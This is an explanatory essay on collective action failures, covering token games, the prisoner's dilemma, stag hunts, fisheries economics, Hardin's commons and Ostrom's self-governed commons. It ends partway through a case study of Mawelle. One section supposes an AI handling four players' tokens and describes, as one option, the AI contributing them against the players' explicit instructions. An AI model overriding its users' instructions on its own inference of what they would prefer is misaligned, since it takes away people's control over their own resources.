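# Collective action failures, and whether an AI should follow the choices people make or the outcomes they would agree on

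## How sensible individual choices can leave everyone worse off

A collective action failure occurs when each person makes the best choice given what the others choose, but the result is worse for everyone than one they could have reached together. Overfishing is the standard example, and traffic jams and air pollution work in much the same way. In a 1739 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, David Hume wrote that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Economists, philosophers and political scientists now study the problem mostly through small games whose payoffs a reader can check by hand. It is also a problem for anyone designing an AI system to serve many people at once, since their individual requests can add up to a result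 that none of them wants.

### Four people and eighty tokens

Four people each hold 20 tokens. Without knowing what the others will do, each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it in. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports a laboratory game with these numbers, and CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game* is a classroom version.

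Each token put into the project returns 1.6 tokens to the group, so the group does best when everyone puts in everything. Each of the four then earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. If nobody gives anything, each leaves with the 20 they started with. If three give everything and one keeps everything, the one who keeps ends up with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, while the three givers get 24 each.

Here is what one player earns, depending on how many of the other three give all their tokens:

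| Others who give everything | Income from giving all 20 | Income from keeping all 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by giving them, because giving 20 returns only 8 to the giver. Keeping everything is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice for a player whatever the others do. When all four keep everything, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing their own choice alone. A player who switched to giving would drop from 20 tokens to 8. Everyone giving is not an equilibrium, because any one player could go from 32 tokens to 44 by free riding, which means enjoying the shared benefit without contributing to it.

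Going from 20 each to 32 each is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. Going from the lopsided result (44 for one, 24 for the rest) to 32 each raises the group's total from 116 to 128, but it isn't a Pareto improvement because the free rider loses 12. So whether "everyone gives" is better for all depends on where the group starts. The lopsided result is also a Pareto improvement on nobody giving, so "better for all" doesn't identify a single answer.

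It also means that three givers can still come out ahead if a fourth person gives nothing, with 24 each instead of 20. Two givers would get only 16 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in larger groups, a subgroup that would gain by paying for everybody tends to have a collective action problem of its own. The feeling that the others are unfairly benefiting makes this problem worse, and the subgroup's members cannot punish the free riders by stopping their own contributions without hurting themselves.

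In general form, with n people who each hold y tokens and give g of them, Fehr and Gächter write the income of person i as

πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), where 0 < a < 1 < na.

Economists call a, the amount each person gets back from one token that anybody gives, the marginal per capita return. The problem arises because a is below 1 while na is above 1. Giving one more token therefore changes the giver's own income by a − 1, which is negative, and the group's total by na − 1, which is positive. With a = 0.4 and n = 4, the giver loses 0.6 and the group gains 0.6.

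Whether a large group faces a harder problem than a small one depends on how a, the return each member gets from one contributed token, changes as the group size n grows. If a project that multiplies tokens by 1.6 has to divide the proceeds among 100 people, a falls to 0.016, and someone who gives 20 tokens gets back about a third of one. But a weather forecast isn't used up when more people use it, so a could stay at 0.4, and each token given would be worth 40 to a group of 100. Keeping one's tokens is the dominant strategy in both cases, but it wastes far more in the second.

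### What people share, and under what rules

The project in the game stands for a public good, which people can enjoy without paying for it and without reducing what is left for others. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) sorts goods by how hard it is to keep people out and how much one person's use reduces what is left. Both are matters of degree, so the categories have no sharp boundaries.

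| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resources: fisheries, groundwater, forests | Public goods: national defence, knowledge, weather forecasts |
| Easy to keep people out | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs |

People acting sensibly as individuals can take too much from a common-pool resource, just as they can give too little to a public good. A farmer who pumps more water from an aquifer gets all of that water, while everyone above the aquifer shares the rise in pumping costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) treats these two closely related problems together, but its model of a shared pasture differs from the token game in two respects. First, herders who keep their cattle off the grass get almost nothing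 from its good condition, so the temptation to graze grows as others hold back. Second, the group's total benefit is not highest when everyone abstains, because an empty pasture feeds no cattle. People who want to save a commons therefore have to agree on how much to take and who takes it, which is harder than agreeing that everyone should give.

A shared resource can have rules that limit who uses it and how. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) distinguish the physical resource from the property rules people apply to it. Under open access, no such rules exist and anyone may take what they like, as in many offshore fisheries before the twentieth century. The same fish could instead belong to a private owner, to the state, or to a community that excludes outsiders and regulates its own members. In their reading, Garrett Hardin predicted in 1968 that every commons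 would be ruined because he assumed that common property and open access were the same thing. The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) also stresses that real commons often have rules that keep some people out.

### Three games that look alike

Different problems can keep a group from a result that all its members prefer, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The three two-person games below illustrate the differences. In each table, the row player's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better.

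The token game is a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play the two-person version a hundred times in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story. Two suspects sit in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would rather that both stayed silent. With the payoffs that Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the social contract*, uses:

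| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting pays 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector.

The assurance game, or stag hunt, goes back to a remark of Rousseau's about hunters. Two of them can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, and either can leave to catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives it these payoffs:

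| Assurance game | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now neither hunter has a dominant strategy. Each does best by matching the other's choice, so the game has two equilibria. Both hunters prefer the one where they hunt stag, but they can get stuck in the one where they hunt hare. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to do either has an expected payoff of 2 from hunting stag and a guaranteed 3 from hunting hare.

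The game of Chicken is named after two drivers who head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. *Social Dilemmas* gives a milder example, in which a busy parent hears that a school party needs refreshments. The parent's first choice is for someone else to bring them, followed by sharing the job, then doing it all alone, and last, the party not happening.

| Chicken | Other helps | Other does not |
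| --- | --- | --- |
| Help | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Do not help | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The equilibria here are the two in which one parent does all the work. Each parent prefers the one in which the other does it, and if both hold out for that, the children go without.

Trust is enough to secure cooperation in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, a hunter who is more than 75% sure that the partner will hunt the stag does better by joining in, because 4 × 0.75 equals the 3 that a hare is worth. Once both hunters are that confident, neither has a reason to leave. If the hunt needed ten companions instead of one, and each decided independently, a hunter would have to be about 97% sure of each of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, even certainty that the other will cooperate doesn't help, since defecting against a cooperator pays 4 and cooperating pays 3. In Chicken,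 confidence that the other parent will bring the food is a reason to stay at home. Pettit, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, makes the same point about promises. Both prisoners can promise silence, but each will break the promise if the payoffs stay the same. Talk helps only if it changes the payoffs, for instance because the prisoners mind breaking their word. People often do mind, and Pettit reports that subjects in experiments cooperate more when they can talk, even about something irrelevant.

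It is therefore worth debating which game people are in, and small physical details can decide it. Skyrms puts two men in a rowing boat with a hot dinner waiting across the lake. If they sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, each man will row whatever the other does, so they have no cooperation problem. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone sends the boat in circles, so each wants to row only if the other does, which makes it a stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records an objection, which it traces to the economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore among others, that the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of cooperation because cooperation is not an equilibrium there, so the "problem" of reaching it has no solution. On that view, most real cases worth discussing are closer to the stag hunt. The token game is a fair reply to this objection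 for groups of strangers who meet once, but a much weaker one for neighbours.

Different aims are enough to cause this problem, even when nobody is selfish. Pettit imagines two prisoners who care only about each other. The prosecutor tells each one that confessing will shorten the other's sentence, so both confess out of kindness and both serve longer than they needed to. Similarly, four agents, each loyal to a different player and trying to maximise that player's tokens, would keep all 80 tokens and deliver 20 to each player.

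### When following a theory defeats its own aims

The philosopher Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave this structure a name that applies to any theory T of what people should do. Someone "successfully follows" T when, of the acts open to them, they do the one that best achieves the aims T gives them. T is *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that if all the members of a group successfully follow T, the aims T gives to each will, as a result, be worse achieved than if none of them had.

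In the token game, four people who successfully follow the theory that each person should do what is best for themselves earn 20 each, while four who all fail to follow it, by giving everything, earn 32 each. None of the players who keep their tokens has made a mistake, because each earns more by keeping than they would have by giving. Parfit argues that self-interest can never be directly self-defeating for one person, since whoever does the best thing for themselves cannot thereby do worse. The theory is self-defeating only for a group, and only when its members have different aims. If all four players wanted the largest total for the group, each would give, because every 20 tokens in the project add 12 to that total.

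Parfit added the word "certain" to his definition to deal with coordination problems, where people can successfully follow a theory in more than one way. In the stag hunt, for example, two self-interested hunters are each doing the best they can given the other's choice, whether both chase hares or both hunt the stag. Following self-interest allows the better result, hunting the stag, but doesn't ensure it. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, calls a theory like this only *possibly* self-defeating. He also argues that neither kind of self-defeat is by itself a reason to reject a theory, whereas Parfit thinks self-defeat does count against a theory of morality.

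Parfit's cases assume that what each person does will not affect what the others do, which is often false when the same people meet again. Skyrms gives an example with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above and a 0.6 chance, after every round, of playing another, so the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Suppose each player either always defects or plays "Trigger", which means cooperating until the other defects and then always defecting. Two Trigger players expect 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each. Someone who always defects against Trigger gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for an expected total of 7, so cooperation is now an equilibrium. Two constant defectors expect 5 each, and a player who switched to Trigger alone would expect only 4, so defection is an equilibrium too. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where trust matters again. If the chance of another round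 is below 0.5, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Real players have many more strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other's last move, and Pettit notes that several of the resulting equilibria are better for both players than permanent defection. Repetition can therefore sustain cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. It also helps less in very large groups, where, as Parfit observes, one person's choice is unlikely to affect what most of the others do later.

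### What did the four players choose?

Suppose each of the four players chooses to keep their 20 tokens, so they all leave with 20. Nobody chose that joint result, because no player could decide for all four. "What people chose" can therefore describe their separate acts, but not the outcome those acts produced.

John Stuart Mill gave an example in 1848, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. All workers would be better off with a nine-hour day than with a ten-hour day, but each one gains by working the tenth hour if most others stop at nine. An observer in the factory would conclude that the workers prefer ten hours, yet they would vote for a legal limit of nine. In the vote, each worker is choosing between nine hours for all and ten hours for all, and cannot free ride on the result. This turns a prisoner's dilemma into a simple matter of coordination, provided the voters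 agree that the limit is worth having. Parfit goes further and suggests that people might vote unanimously for quite drastic limits on themselves that each would exceed if left alone.

Now suppose one AI system handles the tokens of all four players, and each player has told it to keep everything. The AI could follow their actual choices, meaning what people do, or instruct an AI to do for them, in the situation as it stands. It would then keep all 80 tokens, leaving each player with 20, and it would not need to judge what the four might prefer as a group.

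The AI could instead serve the agreed outcome, the result people would settle on if they could talk, make binding agreements and enforce them at no cost. Here that is presumably 32 each. The AI would put in all 80 tokens, against its instructions, and would have to infer what the four would have agreed to.

Or it could help them reach their own agreement. It might show each player the table of incomes, carry offers between them, and collect promises such as "I'll put in 20 tokens if the other three do the same", moving the tokens only once all four had signed. They might settle on 32 each or on some other arrangement. If the talks failed, each player would keep the 20 tokens they started with, which is the disagreement point in this game.

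## The case for outside authority or private property

If the four players only promise each other to give, each still gains by breaking the promise. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes took the same view of agreements in general, writing in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words." On this view, people escape a collective action failure only if an outside authority can punish those who don't cooperate, or if a single owner takes charge of what they had shared.

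In the token game, a modest penalty is enough to make players contribute. If an official fines players 0.65 tokens for every token they keep, a player who keeps all 20 gains 12 tokens but pays 13 in fines. Giving everything becomes the dominant strategy, each player earns 32, and the official never collects a fine. The players are better off as long as the official's services cost each of them less than 12 tokens. Hobbes would presumably have said that an AI helping the four to agree can succeed if it holds their tokens and carries out the deal, but not if it only passes messages between them.

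Someone has to set up the official, and each player might prefer to leave that job to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that founding a state is instead a matter of coordinating on one ruler. Nobody can enjoy the state's protection while staying outside its reach, because its police can coerce everyone. Even a thief who never gets caught wants a state, since people who live in disorder produce little worth stealing. That explains why everyone would want a state, though some people could still leave the risky work of founding it to others. The encyclopedia also records a libertarian complaint that a state with the power to stop free riding has the power to do many other things that this argument could not justify.

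### Gordon's fishery

The economist H. Scott Gordon worked out what happens to a shared resource when no authority or owner controls it. In 1951 the Canadian fisheries department employed him to study the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. The island had many more lobster traps and fishermen than before, but landings had not risen in years, and the fishermen were poor. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces his later theory to what he saw there.

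Gordon published his explanation in 1953 and 1954. Someone deciding whether to join a fishery looks at what the average boat earns. But part of a new boat's catch is fish that the other boats would have caught, so the new boat adds less to the total than it earns. Boats keep joining until average earnings fall to the cost of fishing, and the fishery's whole surplus over cost, which economists call its rent, is gone. "This is why fishermen are not wealthy," Gordon wrote (quoted in Karpoff, 2021, *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*).

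To see this in numbers, let E be the total fishing effort in a season, measured in boat-days, and let the season's catch be worth 100E − E². A boat-day costs 20, so the joint profit is

100E − E² − 20E = 80E − E².

Total profit is highest at E = 40 boat-days, where the catch is worth 2,400 and fishing costs 800, leaving 1,600. The average boat-day brings in fish worth 100 − E, so under open access newcomers keep arriving as long as that is more than the 20 a boat-day costs. They stop at E = 80. With twice as much fishing, the catch is worth a third less, at 1,600, and fishing also costs 1,600, so nobody makes a profit.

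With a fixed number of users, the result lies in between. Suppose n users each choose their own effort e. One user's profit is e × (80 − E). Another boat-day earns that user 80 − E but lowers the value of each of their other boat-days by 1, so they stop adding boat-days when e = 80 − E. If all n users do the same, each puts in 80/(n + 1) boat-days, and their total profit is 6400n/(n + 1)².

| Who fishes | Total effort | Value of catch | Cost | Total profit | Fish stock, as a share of its unfished size |
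| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One owner | 40 | 2,400 | 800 | 1,600 | 60% |
| Two users | 53 | 2,489 | 1,067 | 1,422 | 47% |
| Four users | 64 | 2,304 | 1,280 | 1,024 | 36% |
| Ten users | 73 | 1,983 | 1,455 | 529 | 27% |
| Open access | 80 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 | 20% |

A single owner of a fishery counts all the damage that one more day of fishing by one boat does to the rest of the catch. One of four equal users counts only the damage to their own quarter of the catch, and a newcomer with one small boat counts almost none.

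In 1957 the American biologist Milner Schaefer replaced Gordon's catch curve with the one used in this example, which rises and then falls as effort increases. Gordon had assumed that more effort always brings in more fish, though less and less for each added boat-day. A fish population grows slowly when there are few fish to breed and also when the sea is nearly full, and the catch that fishermen can take year after year equals that growth. Schaefer's version makes the catch per boat-day proportional to the number of fish, and the last column of the table is based on this.

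A lone user who holds back does little good under open access. Karpoff found an early statement of this in a 1919 report by two US government biologists on fishing in Alaska. Whatever one canner leaves in the water to spawn, they wrote, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans."

The economist Anthony Scott proposed in 1955 that one person or body should own the fishery and have the right to keep others out. That owner would choose 40 boat-days and keep the profit of 1,600. A government could get the same effort from an open fishery by charging 40 for each boat-day, which would raise the cost of each to 60 and bring the government the 1,600. Or it could allow each of four users 10 boat-days, and each would earn 400. All these remedies protect the fish equally, but the money goes to different people, so those who accept Gordon's account of the problem can still have good reasons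 to disagree about the remedy. Four users who now earn 256 each would all gain from the equal limits. If one of them became sole owner, the other three would lose everything they earned from fishing, unless the owner compensated them.

The loss Gordon describes is financial, and it can occur while fish are plentiful. If a boat-day cost 60 instead of 20, boats would stop joining at E = 40, when the stock would be at 60% of its unfished size and profit would be zero. A single owner would stop at 20 boat-days and make 400. Karpoff stresses the difference between losing money and depleting the stock, because people who worry only about running out of fish would see nothing wrong. He also notes that the rent disappears completely only if all fishers are alike. If some can fish more cheaply than others, they still make a profit when the last boat to join just breaks even.

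### Olson on large groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson applied similar reasoning to unions, lobbies and other groups with a common aim. Political scientists had commonly treated policy as the sum of the pressures from interested groups, weighted by their size and how much they cared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fallacy of composition. A group may gain from a law even after paying for the campaign, but that doesn't mean any one member gains by paying a share. Karl Marx's account of class conflict has the same problem, since a worker who stays at home also benefits from a successful revolution.

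Olson argued that larger groups fall further short of providing what their members want, because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit from their own contribution and the group is harder to organise. In the fishery, two users lose 11% of the possible profit and ten lose 67%, which fits his claim well. The claim is weaker for a public good such as a weather forecast.

Some groups avoid collective action failure because one member values the shared good enough to provide it alone. Olson called these groups privileged. Suppose one of the four token players gets back 1.2 tokens instead of 0.4 for each token in the project. That player does best by putting in all 20, whatever the others do. If the other three keep theirs, that player ends up with 24 tokens and each of them with 28. The group gets some of the shared good, but the member who wants it most pays for it and ends up with the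 least. Olson thought this was common in small groups and described it as the exploitation of the great by the small.

Olson argues that a large group needs either coercion or selective incentives to act in its common interest. Selective incentives are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A union can bargain for a rule that only members may work at a plant. The American Medical Association offered doctors a journal and help with malpractice suits, and doctors who joined for the journal also paid for lobbying through their dues. Olson's account explains how an organisation survives better than it explains how one starts, because somebody first has to pay for the journal or win the union rule.

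Many people contribute to large causes with no visible reward, which seems to conflict with Olson's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they may have hidden incentives or motives other than self-interest. If enough people act from those other motives, Olson's argument still describes a real temptation but no longer predicts what a group will do.

### Hardin's pasture

Garrett Hardin, an American ecologist, brought the problem to a much wider public with "The Tragedy of the Commons," a 1968 essay in *Science* with more than 46,000 citations by Karpoff's count. Hardin asked readers to imagine a pasture open to all. A herder who adds a cow gets everything the cow brings in, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. So each herder keeps adding cows. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

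Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon," by which he meant coercion that a majority of the people affected had accepted. His examples included taxes and parking meters. This is milder than it sounds, and close to John Stuart Mill's case for a legal limit on working hours. Hardin also allowed that private property could avert the tragedy. He had no faith in appeals to conscience, because people who respond to them lose out to people who don't.

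Historians objected to Hardin's example of a pasture open to all, which he had taken from an 1833 pamphlet by the English economist William Forster Lloyd. Real English commons had local rules that limited who could graze animals and how many, and the system lasted for centuries. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975) accused economists of confusing common property with open access, and Feeny and colleagues later found the same confusion in Hardin. The historians are right about English commons, but their objection doesn't refute Hardin's argument that people will overgraze a pasture if nothing limits them. Villagers limited the number of cows because they expected problems without a limit.

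Hardin eventually conceded this. In his later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, he claims only that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin when resources are limited and desires are unlimited. He adds that even in a commons full of angels, one selfish person is enough to spoil things, first by taking more than the others and then by provoking some of them to do the same.

The fishery with four users gives a rough check on this. If all four hold to 10 boat-days, each earns 400. One who cares only about profit would then fish 25 boat-days and earn 625, and the other three would drop to 250 each. Any of these three could earn more by fishing more. If they all keep adjusting in turn, they reach 16 boat-days and 256 each. Total profit falls from 1,600 to 1,375 when the first user fishes more, and to 1,024 once the others have followed. Hardin was right that the process has two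 stages, but in a group this small the second causes the larger loss, so rules that stop the first user matter partly because they reassure the others.

The revised claim is that a commons without rules will fail if its users are even moderately selfish and have enough demand for what it offers. This is much easier to defend, but it doesn't settle who should make the rules, and it is compatible with Elinor Ostrom's studies of users who govern themselves. Karpoff objects instead that Hardin blamed freedom and a growing population when the real cause was that no one had the right to exclude anyone else. Even two boats can waste part of a fishery's value by racing each other to the best spot. Karpoff thinks Hardin's diagnosis encouraged governments to dictate details such as the length of boats and the mesh of nets, when they could have handed out tradable rights to the fish. He wrote his paper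 for a conference in honour of Harold Demsetz, a leading theorist of property rights, and his sympathy for that approach is clear. But the two-user row of the table supports his point about population.

Population was the main subject of Hardin's essay, and he was wrong about it. He thought that the welfare state let parents pass the cost of their children on to everyone else, and that only giving up "the freedom to breed" could prevent disaster. When he wrote, women worldwide had about five children each on average, and they now have a little over two. China used harsh coercion, and India did for a time, but birth rates also fell steeply in Brazil, Thailand and many other countries whose governments set no limit on family size. Many parents wanted fewer children as more children survived, more girls went to school and contraception became easier to get. An extra child takes a great deal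 of its own parents' money and time, whatever the state pays for, so Hardin's comparison with adding a cow to a shared pasture was weak. His reasoning about the pasture may be sound, but he applied it to people without checking what they wanted.

### Cod, catch shares and the state of the world's fisheries

The best evidence for this view comes from fisheries, and the most famous case is the collapse of the northern cod off Newfoundland. The catch reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, the year of Hardin's essay, and European trawlers took most of it in waters that Canada didn't control. Canada extended its limits to 200 miles in 1977. The cod collapsed anyway, and in 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put some 30,000 people out of work. Commercial fishing reopened on a small scale only in 2024.

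Gordon would have predicted what happened in the 1960s. What happened later is more troubling for believers in outside authority, because by then a capable state was in charge. Canada had pushed out most of the foreign boats and set a quota every year. But government scientists overestimated the number of fish, and ministers were reluctant to cut quotas that kept people in work. Colder water may have made things worse. An authority can stop overfishing only if it knows how many fish there are and is willing to act on that knowledge.

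A quota for the whole fleet also leaves fishers racing to catch as much as they can before the fleet reaches the limit. Catch shares are meant to end this race. The government sets the total catch and gives each fisher, community or cooperative a fixed share of it, which in many schemes they can sell. Holders gain when the stock recovers, because a share of a larger catch is worth more.

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, tested whether catch shares prevent collapse, using data on 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed. The rate among the 121 fisheries with catch shares was about half the rate among the others.

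Because governments might have introduced catch shares mainly in fisheries that were already healthier, the researchers compared catch-share fisheries with similar ones, matched by ecosystem, genus or species. A simple regression had estimated that catch shares reduced the chance of collapse by 13.7 percentage points, and matching lowered that estimate to about 7. The matched comparisons also showed that the benefit grew over time. The share of other fisheries in collapse was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and each year under catch shares roughly offset that rise. They estimated that if every fishery had switched in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse by 2003.

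This is good evidence that something about these fisheries works, but it is less clear that private shares are the reason. Catch-share schemes also come with a scientific limit on the total catch and monitoring to enforce it, while the comparison group includes fisheries with no effective limit. The study measured catches rather than fish numbers, because no worldwide data on fish numbers existed, and catches can fall for reasons other than a shortage of fish. The researchers also warned against a blanket endorsement.

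Two years later, *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability* (Costello, Lynham and colleagues, 2010) repeated the main result but said that later studies both "reinforce and challenge" it. *Ecological Indicators Display Reduced Variation in North American Catch Share Fisheries* (Essington, 2010) found that the main effect was steadier fishing from year to year, with no general increase in the number of fish. The evidence that shares change how people fish is stronger. *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) compared US fisheries that adopted shares with similar ones that didn't, and found that fishers with shares spread their catch over a longer season. Most likely, the limit on the total catch protects the fish, and the shares stop people from wasting money on the race and make the limit easier to live with. Either way, this kind of private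 property depends on a public authority that sets the limit and punishes people who exceed it.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published its latest figures on 2,665 fish stocks in June 2026. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that 37.6% of the stocks are overfished and 62.4% are fished sustainably, the lowest sustainable share so far. That share was 64.5% two years earlier, though part of the drop comes from changes in FAO's methods and from the stocks it added. Manuel Barange, who directs FAO's fisheries division, told UN News (2025) that "we are extracting more than the interest the bank gives us." He thinks poor management is a bigger problem than illegal fishing.

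Differences between regions support Gordon's model. Wyke (2026), in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*, lists all 15 monitored Antarctic stocks as sustainable, but only 58 of 127 in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Wyke was writing for the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies well-managed fisheries and so has an interest in concluding that management works. Places with weak management also tend to have more fishing boats, so it is hard to say how much of the difference management explains.

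Tuna have one of the best records, with just over 91% of assessed stocks classed as sustainable. They swim between the waters of many countries, and no world government can tell those countries what to catch. The countries negotiate limits through regional organisations and apply them to their own fleets. So each boat is subject to an outside authority, but the governments are not, and Hobbes would have expected their agreements to fail.

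Tuna are also valuable enough to pay for their management. FAO found that 62.4% of stocks were sustainable, but that these supplied 72.6% of the fish landed by volume, because governments take better care of large, productive stocks. Demsetz argued in 1967 that people create exclusive rights when going without them costs more than defining and enforcing them, and fisheries seem to follow that rule. Barange told Mongabay that full management of a cheap fish such as the Senegalese sardinella would be "financially crippling" to set up. For small fisheries he recommends cheaper methods, including co-management, in which the government shares the work with the people who fish.

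## The case that users can govern a commons themselves

Co-management gives fishers part of a job that Hardin would have given to a government or a private owner. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom went further in *Governing the Commons* (1990), arguing that people who share a pasture or a canal can often make the rules, watch each other and punish cheats themselves. They usually know one another and can talk, so they can change payoffs that a theorist would treat as fixed. Ostrom also devoted a chapter to groups that had failed or might soon fail.

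### Herders who write their own contract

Ostrom starts with two herders who share a meadow. If both limit their herds, each earns 10, and if both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each herder earns 1 more by overgrazing, whatever the other does.

If a government's inspector never made mistakes, a fine of 2 for overgrazing would make holding back the better choice. Suppose, though, that the inspector judges each herder correctly only 70% of the time. A herder who overgrazes then expects to pay 1.4 in fines, and one who obeys expects to pay 0.6. The difference of 0.8 is less than the 1 that overgrazing brings in, so both herders overgraze again. A fine of 2 works only if the inspector is right more than 75% of the time. A larger fine would work with a less accurate inspector, but it would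 also take more from innocent herders. Ostrom thinks such errors are more common than policy analysts assume.

In her alternative, the herders write a contract and pay someone to enforce it. Either herder can veto it, so they will agree only to equal grazing and an equal split of the cost. If enforcement costs 4 in total, each herder earns 8. Each gains from signing as long as their share of the cost is below 10, and neither is worse off if the talks fail. Sports leagues similarly hire officials to enforce rules the teams have accepted.

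Hobbes could fairly point out that this contract still needs an enforcer, but the herders decide which rules are enforced. They also know the meadow better than a distant official does, and they see each other's animals every day. An AI carrying out a deal written by the four token players would be in much the same position as the herders' enforcer.

### Törbel, Valencia and Alanya

The Swiss village of Törbel has regulated its high pastures since at least 1483, when residents signed articles setting up an association to manage them. Ostrom takes her account from the anthropologist Robert Netting. Villagers own their gardens, grain fields and vineyards privately but share the summer pasture and the forest. Only citizens may use the common land, and an outsider who buys a farm gets no right to use it. Under a rule from 1517, no citizen may send more cows up the mountain than they can feed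 through the winter.

That rule is easy to check. The cows all go up together, and the village counts them straight away because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on the count. Anyone who sends too many pays a fine to an official, who keeps half of it. Owners also owe work on the paths and corrals, usually in proportion to the number of cattle they own. For timber, the village forester marks the trees, and teams of households cut them and stack the logs in equal piles. A lottery then decides who gets which pile, so nobody gains by making one pile bigger than the rest.

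The winter rule protects the pasture only if hay is scarcer than summer grass, which seems to have been true in most of the Swiss Alps. Researchers rarely report overgrazing there, and some of the cases they do report are pastures that several villages used without common rules.

Water in eastern Spain is more dangerous to share, and farmers there have sometimes fought over it. Eighty-four farmers on two of Valencia's canals met in a monastery in May 1435 to write down who had rights to the water, who would maintain the canals and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Some of their rules were already centuries old. Water rights are tied to the land. When water is low, as it usually is, farmers take turns from the head of the channel to the tail. Each farmer may take as much as the crops need, without wasting any, and anyone who isn't ready misses the turn. In a severe drought, the crops that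 most need water get it first.

The farmers on each canal elect a syndic, who must farm land there himself. He employs guards, but the next farmer in line is often nearby, waiting for the water, and has good reason to notice if a neighbour takes too long. On Thursday mornings the syndics sit as a court outside Valencia's cathedral. They hear disputes without lawyers and decide on the spot, and the syndic of the canal involved takes no part in the decision.

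Nearby Castellón had a similar system, and its books of fines survive for two years. They list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486, most of them for a few pennies or less. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal water. The books record roughly 200 thefts a year, or 0.8% of those chances. Guards must have missed some thefts, but the true rate would reach 10% only if they missed more than nine in ten.

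Nobody knows exactly how the older systems began, but the fishers of Alanya, on the Turkish coast, built theirs in the 1970s. About 100 of them had been competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. After a decade of trial and error, they had a list of named fishing spots, far enough apart that one net didn't block the fish heading for the next. Every September, each licensed fisher draws a spot by lot. Each boat then moves one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day until May, so everyone gets a turn at the good spots.

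Anyone who sneaks into a good fishing spot in Alanya will find its rightful user there at dawn, ready to defend it. The other fishers will support the rightful user because they want the same protection when their own turn comes. They have settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse. Ostrom still rated the arrangement as fragile because it doesn't limit the number of fishers or give them a regular forum for changing the rules.

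### How Mawelle ended up with 108 nets

Mawelle, a fishing village in southern Sri Lanka, had a rotation at least as clever as Alanya's. Its fishers used nets half a mile long that took at least eight men to haul in, and the beach had room for only two nets at a time. The owners set an order that gave each net a turn at the best place and the best time of day. The anthropologist Paul Alexander spent two years there and never saw a dispute about the order, although the village had three murders and 17 serious assaults in that time.

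The rotation shared out the beach but did not limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares. With 20 nets, a man with one share got 1/160 of the year's catch. If his two sons inherited that share together, each would get 1/320. If one son inherited the share and the other helped build a new net, each would get 1/168. Every family had the same reason to build, although extra nets added nothing to the total catch.

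Mawelle could have used 20 to 30 nets well. It had 32 in 1933, 71 in 1945 and 108 by 1966. In 1971 the average net was used seven times.

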